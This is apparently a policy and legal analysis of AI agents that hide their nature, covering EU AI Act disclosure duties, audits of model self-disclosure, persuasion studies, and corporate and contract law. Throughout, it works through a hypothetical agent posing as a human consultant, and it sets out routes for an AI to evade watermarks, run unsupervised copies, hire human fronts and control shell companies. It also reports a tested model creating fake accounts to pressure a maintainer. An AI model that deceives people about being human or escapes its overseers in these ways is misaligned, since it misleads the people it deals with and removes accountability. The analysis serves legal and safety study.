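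In all three cases the AI company must also mark the text for software to detect.

If the founder instead built the agent in-house on top of someone else's model and put it to work under the firm's name, the consultancy would be the provider and would owe the notice and the marks itself. Either way, the firm's email would no longer carry the visible notice if the firm hired one employee to read and send the messages.

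### Someone to fine

Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, so a consultancy with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. EU institutions can face fines of up to €750,000.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own bodies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the jam maker could report the consultancy if he learned that his adviser was not a real person.

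Market surveillance, the system the EU uses for products, and the Act's definitions of provider and deployer are based on the assumption that somebody made the product or is using it. A deployer must have *authority* over the system, which the European Commission explains as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. The founder of the consultancy decided to deploy the agent but no longer decides how it is used. A market surveillance authority would probably still treat the firm as the deployer, since the agent works in its name.

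### When the AI goes against its provider

If a provider built an agent to identify itself, and the agent stopped doing so because clients buy more from a human, the provider could argue that Article 50(1) is a duty about design and that it designed the agent properly. The Commission reads the duty more strictly, expecting providers to ensure that people are informed effectively and consistently throughout the system's life. On that reading, the provider is in breach whatever instructions it gave, though the authority setting the fine could consider that the breach was unintentional. If the Court of Justice adopted the stricter reading, providers would have a reason to monitor their agents after release.

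The marks are harder for an agent to evade, because the provider can add them inside the model or after the text leaves it, outside the agent's control. An agent that lies about being human would still produce marked text while it used the provider's service, but it could avoid the marks by having a model whose output isn't marked write the text.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act says present "systemic risk", must also mitigate that risk. The Commission suggests that this could include, where appropriate, measures built into the model to identify AI interactions. Such measures would apply to more than one product because they are part of the model itself.

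The Act is less useful if an AI sets up its own copy of a freely downloadable model. Open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but a developer who releases only a model has no duties under that article, because those fall on whoever turns the model into a system. If an AI did that, the system would have no provider as the Act defines the term. Unauthorized use in the EU also does not by itself make a provider subject to these duties if the provider is outside the EU and the system was never on the EU market. Authorities may still treat the output as non-compliant, but they would have to find someone to act against.

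Having a person publish an AI's work doesn't necessarily close this gap. Suppose an AI running on such a copy pays a man to publish its articles about food safety under his own name, and he posts them unread. His readers get the text from him, so they aren't in direct contact with the AI. He has no authority over the AI, and the European Commission doesn't treat people who only pass on AI content made by others as deployers. It only encourages them to keep existing marks and labels. The AI can't be a deployer because it isn't a person. The man may be breaking other laws, but under the interpretation in the Commission's guidelines, nobody has broken Article 50.

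## Do bots disclose themselves, and does disclosure change what people do?

Almost all the evidence on whether AI systems identify themselves dates from before August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duties took effect, so companies may be doing better now. The older evidence still shows how AI systems behave when nobody is thinking much about disclosure, which is roughly the situation of an agent whose operator has stopped reading its messages.

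### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and several products that companies use to automate sales and personnel work. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI.

Staufer and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by the end of 2025 and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are bots anyway. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries but got substantial comments on only four agents. Makers of business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers, which in the food-labelling consultancy would mean the founder.

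Agents also differ in how they identify themselves to websites. When a browser requests a page, it sends a short text naming the software. A site can use this text and the network address to guess who is visiting. Seven of the 30 agents have published names and address ranges that sites can use to recognize them. Six send a text like an ordinary Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site check that a request came from it.

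### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over whether an agent must identify itself to a website has reached the American courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that can shop for its user. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's general position is that AI assistants fetching things for a user "work just like a human assistant".

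The public dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

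Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers and publishers keep AI shopping agents out. That may be slightly overstated, since the appeal concerned a preliminary order under hacking law and did not decide whether an agent may conceal what it is. But for now Amazon has lost the most obvious way to force Perplexity's agent, Comet, to identify itself. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act may not give a European shop a better way, because it requires disclosure to people, not to servers.

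When a shopper asks Comet to buy detergent, the user is easy to identify. If the consultancy's agent ordered testing kits that nobody had asked for, a court would presumably treat the firm as the visitor to the shop, but the shop would learn nothing about who had decided to buy them.

### Asking a model what it is

In June 2024, WIRED magazine asked several chatbots whether they were human. OpenAI's voice bot did not claim to be. A Meta character modelled on the chef Roy Choi did claim to be human, saying "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love" while the caption under its picture read "AI by Meta". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted these tests when it considered AB 410, a bill that would have required bots to answer the question truthfully.

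Researchers have since gone beyond such anecdotes and counted how often models disclose that they are AI. They vary the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation starts, and then ask the model about itself.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models in text for *Disclosure By Design* (2026). They asked each model whether it was a human or an AI in 20 ways, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, and repeated each combination ten times. With a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models almost always admitted to being AIs. When the prompt said only that the model was a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of them admitted it less than half the time.

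Gausen and Wallbridge then worked on a larger benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), which covers 17 text models and 6 speech models and uses questions that real people wrote or spoke in five languages. It gave the models roles such as bank employee or online date. When asked outright, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so a company can evidently change this behaviour a lot between models. All the Google models were near the bottom. AI companies have since released newer models, which may disclose more or less often.

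Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested a case closer to the consultancy's invented expert. He gave sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. On this first question, models playing the neurosurgeon revealed that they were AIs 3.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the financial adviser. Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so his results show how often a model volunteers that it is an AI, not how often it lies when asked directly.

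| Audit | What the model was asked | No role | Playing a role | Told to hide that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diep, 16 models | How it came by its expertise | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Gausen and colleagues, 6 models in text | Whether it is an AI | Almost 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, the best 3 text and best 3 speech models | Whether it is an AI | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

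The last column matters most for the law because Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for disclosure, but in these tests whoever wrote the system prompt could switch disclosure off with a sentence like "Never say you are AI." That sentence can be written by a customer of the provider or by an AI agent that sets up a second model to handle its correspondence.

Disclosure is harder to restore than to suppress. Gausen and colleagues began their prompts with "Always disclose you are AI when asked", but disclosure stayed below 25% when the prompt also told the model to hide that it was an AI. Diep had more success with "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", which raised the neurosurgeon persona's disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, but his prompts never told the model to conceal anything. A general instruction to prioritize honesty barely helped. Gausen and colleagues therefore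 want developers to train disclosure into the model, where a customer can't remove it by editing a prompt.

A model may also conceal what it is without being told to. In *RealityTest*, models disclosed that they were AI much less often in scenarios such as scams and fake dating profiles than in customer-service scenarios, although neither set of instructions mentioned disclosure. Diep's models weren't told to lie either; they were only given a biography. The consultancy's agent has already written a biography for its consultant.

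### People rarely ask, and guess badly

These audits mostly measure the easy case, in which someone asks outright whether they are talking to an AI. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard the end of an ambiguous conversation and said what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Others asked whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call. About 37% didn't probe at all, though some of those people had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were rarest in the deception scenarios, which is understandable on a dating app, where asking could put off a real person.

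People who don't ask whether they are talking to a bot have to judge from the conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured how well people do this, using the form of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. The 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online volunteers who participated took turns as the judge and the human contestant. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

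A judge who can't tell an AI from a human should pick the AI as the human about half the time. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it over the actual human in 73% of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, was picked in 56%. Without a persona, the two models fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the judges were not simply guessing every time. Models also passed a fifteen-minute version of the test, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

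Most judges made small talk. The most accurate ones typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, which few people would do to a consultant they were thinking of hiring. The judges also knew that one of the two contestants was a machine. A cheese maker who opens the consultancy's chat window has had no such warning, which probably makes him less likely than the judges to recognize a bot.

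Bergen remarks, however, that the models could seem human but were less able to work out how to do so on their own, because they needed a person to write the persona. If that is still true, it would hamper an AI that was hiding on its own initiative. It may soon stop being true, or may have already, since OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran their fifteen-minute version of the test.

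Other experiments give milder results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. People seem to do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, which is discouraging for automated detection.

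Researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments for months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They didn't tell the members, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

In July 2026, an AI model being tested at the UK AI Security Institute created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute reported no resulting harm, but the episode suggests that a model may invent people during a task even when no operator has given it a persona.

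### Labels and persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested what happens when a disclosure notice appears and the reader believes it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

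The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label (a gap of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Messages labeled as AI-written moved support about one point less than those labeled as human-written, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Only older participants reacted measurably worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

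The result has limits. The label described an *expert* AI model, which is more flattering than the plain notice a law would require. Gallegos and colleagues chose obscure policies on purpose, so that people would be open to persuasion, and corrected the factual errors in the messages. They ran the experiment in 2024 and designed it to detect a three-point gap between the AI and human labels, so it could have missed a smaller one.

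Other work has found that labels do have an effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, which are small to moderate but clear effects. People were also slightly less willing to share the labelled posts.

The two findings are compatible. A photograph of a flooded street persuades because it seems to record a flood, so a label saying a machine made it removes the reason to believe it. An argument about paying student athletes has the same premises whoever wrote it. If this is right, labels should matter most when readers have to trust the source and least when they can judge the reasoning themselves. The consultancy's case is mixed, since a client can check a quoted regulation but has to trust the claim of twenty years' experience in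 dairies.

Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the discussion reduced belief in the theories, and did so more among those who thought they were talking to a human.

### Labels and trust

Disclosure affects people's opinion of the source more than their response to the argument. In one experiment surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but were just as ready to use the advice or pass it on. In another, people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. That seems to contradict Gallegos and colleagues, but they point out that people's ratings of a political message do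 not reliably predict whether it changes their minds.

Schilke and Reimann studied people who disclose using AI, rather than bots that disclose being AI. In experiments published in 2025, they found that others trusted these people less than people who did not mention it. This gives a proxy her own reason to keep quiet, whether or not the AI asks her to. The freelancer who pastes an AI's advice into her emails loses standing with the cheese maker if she says where the advice comes from.

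In a 2019 field experiment, Luo and colleagues had a chatbot make sales calls, and far fewer customers bought when it said at the start that it was a bot. Customers have had years to get used to talking machines since then, so the result is a poor guide to the size of the effect today. It still explains why a business might want to avoid disclosure.

Labels on some messages may also change how people read the rest. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* discusses earlier research on fact-checking, which found that when platforms marked some false stories as false, readers became more inclined to believe unmarked false stories. AI notices may not work the same way, but if they do, each bot that labels itself makes unlabelled messages look slightly more human. The California Assembly's privacy committee instead expected labels to make people more watchful.

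### When it pays to put a person in front

How much an operator loses by disclosing a bot therefore depends on the operator's goal. An operator who wants to change a reader's mind with a sound argument seems to lose little, and so has little reason to hide the bot. One who wants a sale, a long contract or private information may lose more, because people's willingness to give these depends on how much they trust whoever is asking.

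Putting a human in front of the AI can recover some of that trust. If an employee reads and sends the AI's drafts, the consultancy doesn't have to give the EU's notice, and the unchanged text is just as persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues ran a rough test of this when they labeled some AI-written messages as human-written. Those messages were about one point more persuasive than messages labeled as AI-written, possibly by chance. So the employee would not make the arguments noticeably stronger. Her value would be in making customers more willing to deal with the firm at all, which the experiment did not measure.

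None of these experiments compared a labelled bot with a paid human relaying a bot's words over months of business, so the size of the incentive to hire such a person is a guess. An operator who is willing to break the law and doesn't expect it to be enforced can save the employee's wages by having the bot pose as a human. A bot will deny being a bot if one sentence in its instructions tells it to, and most customers won't ask.

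An operator who wants to stay within the rules, or who expects an inspector to check, has more reason to put a person in front than a bot. Stricter enforcement of disclosure duties against bots therefore has the awkward side effect of making human staff more attractive, whether managers or an AI make the firm's decisions.

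## Which contracts and company roles need a human being?

A firm that hires someone to send its AI's emails does so to win trust or to avoid giving a bot-disclosure notice. It usually does not need a human to make a contract. In most countries an agreement can take any form, including one without a signature, unless a statute requires a particular form. A phone call is enough to hire a plumber, and a bicycle shop's website can sell bicycles while the owner is asleep.

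### Contracts that software can make

Two American laws, written with web shops in mind, cover contracts made by programs. Congress passed E-SIGN in 2000, and every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999. Both use the term *electronic agent* for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. The term is misleading, because such a program isn't a legal agent. Under section 14 of UETA, two of these programs can make a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also make a contract with a human who clicks a button knowing what the click will do.

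UETA's official comments assume that an "electronic agent" is software that follows preset instructions. They add that AI programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, in which case courts could read the term more broadly.

Neither E-SIGN nor UETA makes the program a party to the contract. E-SIGN protects an automated contract only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the UETA comments treat the program as that person's tool. If a food-labelling consultancy's AI agent orders forty allergen tests at three in the morning, the consultancy owes the laboratory for them.

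The UN's trade-law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that takes the same approach and was written with AI in mind. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. An automated system's actions count as those of whoever uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute them. The text also suggests a rule that a party can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. A laboratory that received an order for forty thousand tests from a three-person firm would therefore probably have to check with the firm before starting work. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

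An AI that has copied itself onto a rented server and works for nobody has no user, so E-SIGN's condition isn't met and there is probably no contract. A hosting company that takes payment in advance will still supply the server, because it sees an ordinary customer. The missing contract matters only if someone goes to court, where the AI couldn't sue over a server that went offline and the company would have nobody to sue over damage. An AI with no person behind it could therefore buy whatever it can pay for upfront. It would have more trouble getting a five-year lease, because the landlord wants someone to sue if the rent stops.

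The EU draws a sharper line between humans and companies. Under its 2014 eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company or other legal person instead creates an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from it and hasn't been altered since. The strongest grade of signature, called "qualified", has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal only creates a presumption that the document's origin and content are genuine. A human has to prove their identity and authority when the company first obtains the certificate for a qualified seal. After that, a server can seal documents such as invoices automatically, so an AI that controls the server can use the company's seal.

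A signature is harder to automate lawfully because the signatory has to keep the means of signing under his own control. But if he gives his phone and PIN to an assistant or an AI, the resulting signature looks the same as one he made himself.

### The exceptions

Some contracts do need a signature, and a few need another human to watch.

| Contract or document | Where | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
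| Guarantee of someone else's debt | England, most US states | A written document that the guarantor or an authorized person has signed |
| Sale of goods for $500 or more | Most US states | A signed written record, with exceptions |
| Contract to sell land | England | A written contract with both sides' signatures |
| Contract to sell land | Germany | A notary |
| Deed | England | A signature in front of a witness |
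| Deed that goes on the public land records | Most US states | A notary's confirmation that the signer appeared and signed |
| Founding a limited company (GmbH) or selling shares in one | Germany | A notary |

A signature requirement alone does little to stop software from signing contracts. American law accepts a typed name or an automatic process as a signature if a person adopts it with the intention of signing, so a firm can let its ordering system sign for $5,000 worth of jars. English courts can be just as lenient. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a judge held that the footer a solicitor's email program added automatically was a good enough signature for a sale of land beside Lake Windermere, because someone had set up the footer.

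Witnesses and notaries are a firmer obstacle. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2019 that a deed's witness must be physically present and can't watch by video. A German notary reads the document aloud and explains its consequences, so a person fronting for an AI might give himself away if he doesn't understand the deal. But a notary mainly checks the signer's identity, understanding and willingness, and a well-briefed front would pass all three checks.

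Businesses often ask for more than the law requires. A bank that lends to a small company usually wants the owner's personal guarantee, and such guarantees may bring a human into deals more often than any statute does.

### Signing for someone the other side never hears of

The person who signs a contract doesn't have to be the one who wanted it. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought much of the land for its Florida site through companies with unfamiliar names so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices. The American rule for individuals who buy on someone's behalf in this way is in section 6.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. If a legal agent with authority makes a contract for an undisclosed principal, both become parties to it, unless the contract excludes the principal. The seller can enforce the contract against the agent or, after discovering the principal, generally against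 the principal instead.

A hidden decision-maker doesn't by itself make a contract defective, but a seller can cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and either the agent or the principal had notice that the seller would not have dealt with the principal. In the 1920 English case *Said v Butt*, a man who had quarrelled with a theatre's management sent a friend to buy his ticket for an opening night. The manager turned the man away at the door, and the court held that he had no contract.

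The rule that makes both an agent and a hidden client parties to a contract only partly applies when the client is an AI, because an AI can't hold rights or owe obligations and so can't be a principal. If a woman signs a lease in her own name because an AI pays her to, she is a party to the lease and owes the rent. The AI is not a party, so the landlord has no one else to ask for the rent unless a person or company was operating the AI.

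She might instead sign "for Mr Hale", a client the AI invented. Under section 6.04 of the Restatement, she becomes a party to the contract herself if she knew, or had reason to know, that he doesn't exist. If she had no reason to know, section 6.10 still treats her as having promised that she had authority to sign for him, and the landlord can claim damages for the broken promise.

This ought to make proxies who know about it cautious, but it does little to deter someone with no savings to lose. It also gives an AI a reason to offer its proxies a company to sign for, because a director who signs for a company normally binds the company and not herself.

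### Where a company needs a human

How many humans a company needs depends on where it registers and in what form. Among common company forms in the United States, the limited liability company (LLC) has the fewest formal requirements. Its owners are called members. In Delaware, the public filing that creates an LLC must name the company and its registered agent, a local office that accepts legal papers, but need not name any member or manager. An "authorized person" must sign it. The company must also give its registered agent the name and phone number of a natural person who can receive messages. Members and managers can be companies.

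The rules for corporations are stricter. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person. In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, and the others may be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban nearly all companies from serving as directors, but no government has brought the ban into force. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that it had given a computer program called VITAL a seat on its board. The program was not a director under Hong Kong law, so the seat was only an agreement by the human directors to consult it before investing.

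A human director who approves whatever an AI proposes still satisfies both the Delaware rule and the British one, but may breach other duties. British directors must exercise independent judgement. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff, or an outside "person" with expert competence, but it is unsettled whether an AI's recommendation fits any of these. Directors owe such duties to the company, so the company, its shareholders or a liquidator would usually be the ones to complain. If an AI runs the company and the only shareholder has lost interest, nobody is likely to complain until the company runs out of money.

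A company that wants a US tax number, which it needs for most bank accounts and for hiring, files Form SS-4 with the Internal Revenue Service. The form must name a "responsible party", who must be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. The instructions define this as the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, or who exercises effective control over it. Applicants are told not to name a nominee, someone who has only limited authority while the company is being set up. The applicant signs the form under penalty of perjury.

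Unlike the rules on directors, this form requires the applicant to name whoever is really in charge. If that is an AI, the only truthful answer may be the name of an owner who has stopped paying attention. But the tax authority relies on applicants to be honest, and its website issues most tax ID numbers within minutes.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of any company that reports to the US securities regulator to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act is willful, a penalty that makes sense only for a human.

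An executive who signs false accounts can escape conviction if they didn't know the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. His lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden a fraud of more than $2 billion from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive who signed accounts that an AI had falsified could try the same defence. The law doesn't apply to small private firms like the consultancy.

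### The company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed in 2014 that American LLC law might already allow a company with no humans in it. His method has five steps:

1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. He adopts an operating agreement, the private document that sets out how the company works.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
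4. He transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
5. He resigns as a member.

If the company survives the last step, it is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and has to do what the AI decides. The AI never becomes a legal person itself, but for most purposes controlling the company would be as good as being one.

The fifth step is the weak one. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written a long reply to him, thinks Bayern misreads the law and that the ninety days are more likely meant to give a company time to find a new member after the last one dies or leaves. Delaware's statute is a bigger obstacle to the plan, because the company survives only if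 somebody steps in as a member. An operating agreement is also a contract among members, or a single member's declaration, so if the members have gone it's hard to say who is still agreeing to anything. Bayern's fallback is to have two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. A judge might accept that literally, or might treat it as a trick and dissolve both. No court seems to have faced the question.

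Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He thinks software can lawfully have complete control of most kinds of company in most countries, with or without Bayern's device. He expects such companies to do best at crime, because they have no human controllers to punish. An AI could also trade under a company's identity while hiding that it is an AI, which would amount to covert AI authority. He doubts that governments can stop this, because they mostly don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another state that wants its fees.

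According to John Nay's current summary, he and Daniel Gervais argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in the law of several American states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge, and asked what the law should do about it.

For an AI trying to stay hidden, LoPucki's version matters more than Bayern's. An ordinary LLC with one inattentive human owner looks like millions of others, whereas a company with no members would look odd to any bank or supplier that asked who owned it.

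### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to replace the country's 1972 companies law. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill's centerpiece as a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run, with or without human shareholders. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, existing Argentine law does not allow a company without persons, whether humans or entities that humans represent.

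The government's May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest than the publicity suggested. It has two relevant company forms. One is the *automated company*, an ordinary company that does its business through AI agents and needs no staff for everyday operations. It must declare this in its articles, put the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay out of its own assets for any damage its systems cause. The draft's general rules still apply, so its administrators must be humans or legal persons, and a legal person serving as administrator must appoint one human to do the job permanently.

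The other form is for a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which follows rules written in software, often on a blockchain. It needs at least one human legal representative, whose name goes on the public register and who acts for the company whenever a human is required. It also needs a *promoter*, the person who signs the founding document and gives a name, address and tax number. If anti-money-laundering law requires the company to register, one of its representatives must serve as compliance officer. The software has to link every share to a holder whose identity somebody has checked.

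The promoter's unlimited liability, which press accounts mention as a safeguard, covers only the obligations of setting up the company. It ends once the company is registered and has taken over those obligations. After that, the representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of his powers, or breaking the law, the company's articles or his instructions. Someone who lent his name as representative and lawfully did as the software directed would therefore seem to face little risk of liability.

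The draft is much harsher on another kind of front. Like the current law, it bans hidden members and *prestanombres*, people who lend their names as members for someone else. They are liable without limit for whatever the company can't pay. On a plain reading, this would catch someone who held shares for an AI, even though the AI couldn't be the hidden member. The ban less clearly covers a paid administrator who holds no shares.

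On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that the bill would change to require the administrators of an automated company to include at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called the change radical, on the ground that the original bill had required no responsible human. That is true of the article on automated companies taken alone, but the May draft's rules on administrators and DAO representatives already ultimately required one. The new requirement seems to be competence, and Bullrich's announcement did not specify how it would be measured.

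Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's company registry, had made a similar point in June, telling Perfil that the media had read more into the bill than it contained and that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina. In the May draft, the company is the legal person and uses AI to do business, but the bill's opponents still describe it as making AI a legal person. In *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026), Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative calls that idea irresponsible and dangerous. The bill was still in committee on 27 September, when Pessarini wrote.

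### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan goes further because it puts an AI in charge of day-to-day management. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* article, now heads Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. He and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, described the design in a Fortune opinion piece (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could own property, take on debts, and sue and be sued at its AI agent's direction.

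An AIC would have a single member, a human or an entity, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member wouldn't owe the AIC's debts unless the member had underfunded it or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell those it deals with that it is an authorized test entity, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the state's chief justice would decide which AICs to admit, and officials could suspend one or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs couldn't engage in banking, and the program would end after thirty months.

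Because the member can be an entity, nothing in this description guarantees that a human is directly behind an AIC. The admissions committee could require one, which would be a more thorough check than any an ordinary Delaware LLC goes through.

A state committee finished drafting the legislation in June 2026, but the General Assembly won't consider it before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware. The main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news site that an AIC could do anything a company can do, including filing lawsuits. Asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but he didn't think any company would try it.

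Some specialists are unconvinced. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability, and notes that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the program wrote the proposal with the founder whose firm is building it. The state also has a financial interest. Companies registered in Delaware already supply about a third of its revenue, more than $2 billion, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of entity would be a huge benefit. LoPucki worried about this competition for fees.

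An AI that wanted others to believe a human was in charge would avoid the proposed legal forms for AI-run businesses. An Argentine automated company's name would show that it was automated, and an AIC would have to announce its status. The AI would choose an ordinary company instead, which remains available in both places. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will exist whatever the law does, and that a legal form makes them visible. President Javier Milei makes much the same case for Argentina's bill. This may be true of operators with nothing to hide.

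### Bills against AI personhood

Other American states have gone the opposite way. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, along with animals and inanimate objects, and Utah followed in 2024. A more detailed bill, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", was proposed in Missouri. According to the summary in Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, an AI could not be a person, a spouse, an owner of property, or an officer, director or manager of any company. Any appointment of an AI to such a role would be void. An AI's assets would belong to the human or organization responsible for it.

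A ban on appointing AI directors does not prevent covert AI authority, in which nobody has appointed the AI and the register shows a validly appointed human director. The bill would weaken Bayern's company, since an operating agreement that makes software the manager looks like a void appointment. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a Delaware AIC with customers in Missouri, because American courts usually govern a company's internal management by the law of the state that created it.

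The bill's less prominent provisions would matter more. Owners would have to oversee any AI that could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. A court could also hold the people behind a shell company directly accountable for significant harm if they had deliberately underfunded the company to avoid paying for the damage. If the consultancy's allergen advice made someone in St. Louis ill, both rules would apply to its founder, who no longer reads his agent's messages.

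### The consultancy's second company

In step (b) of the example, the agent wants to form a company and hire a laboratory to test food samples. Hiring the laboratory is easier, because the founder's existing firm can make the contract without him. The agent emails the laboratory, accepts its standard terms and pays the invoice, and under UETA the contract binds the firm. If the laboratory wants a signature on its order form, the agent might type the invented consultant's name. That would be a lie about who works at the firm, but the firm named on the form is real and still has to pay.

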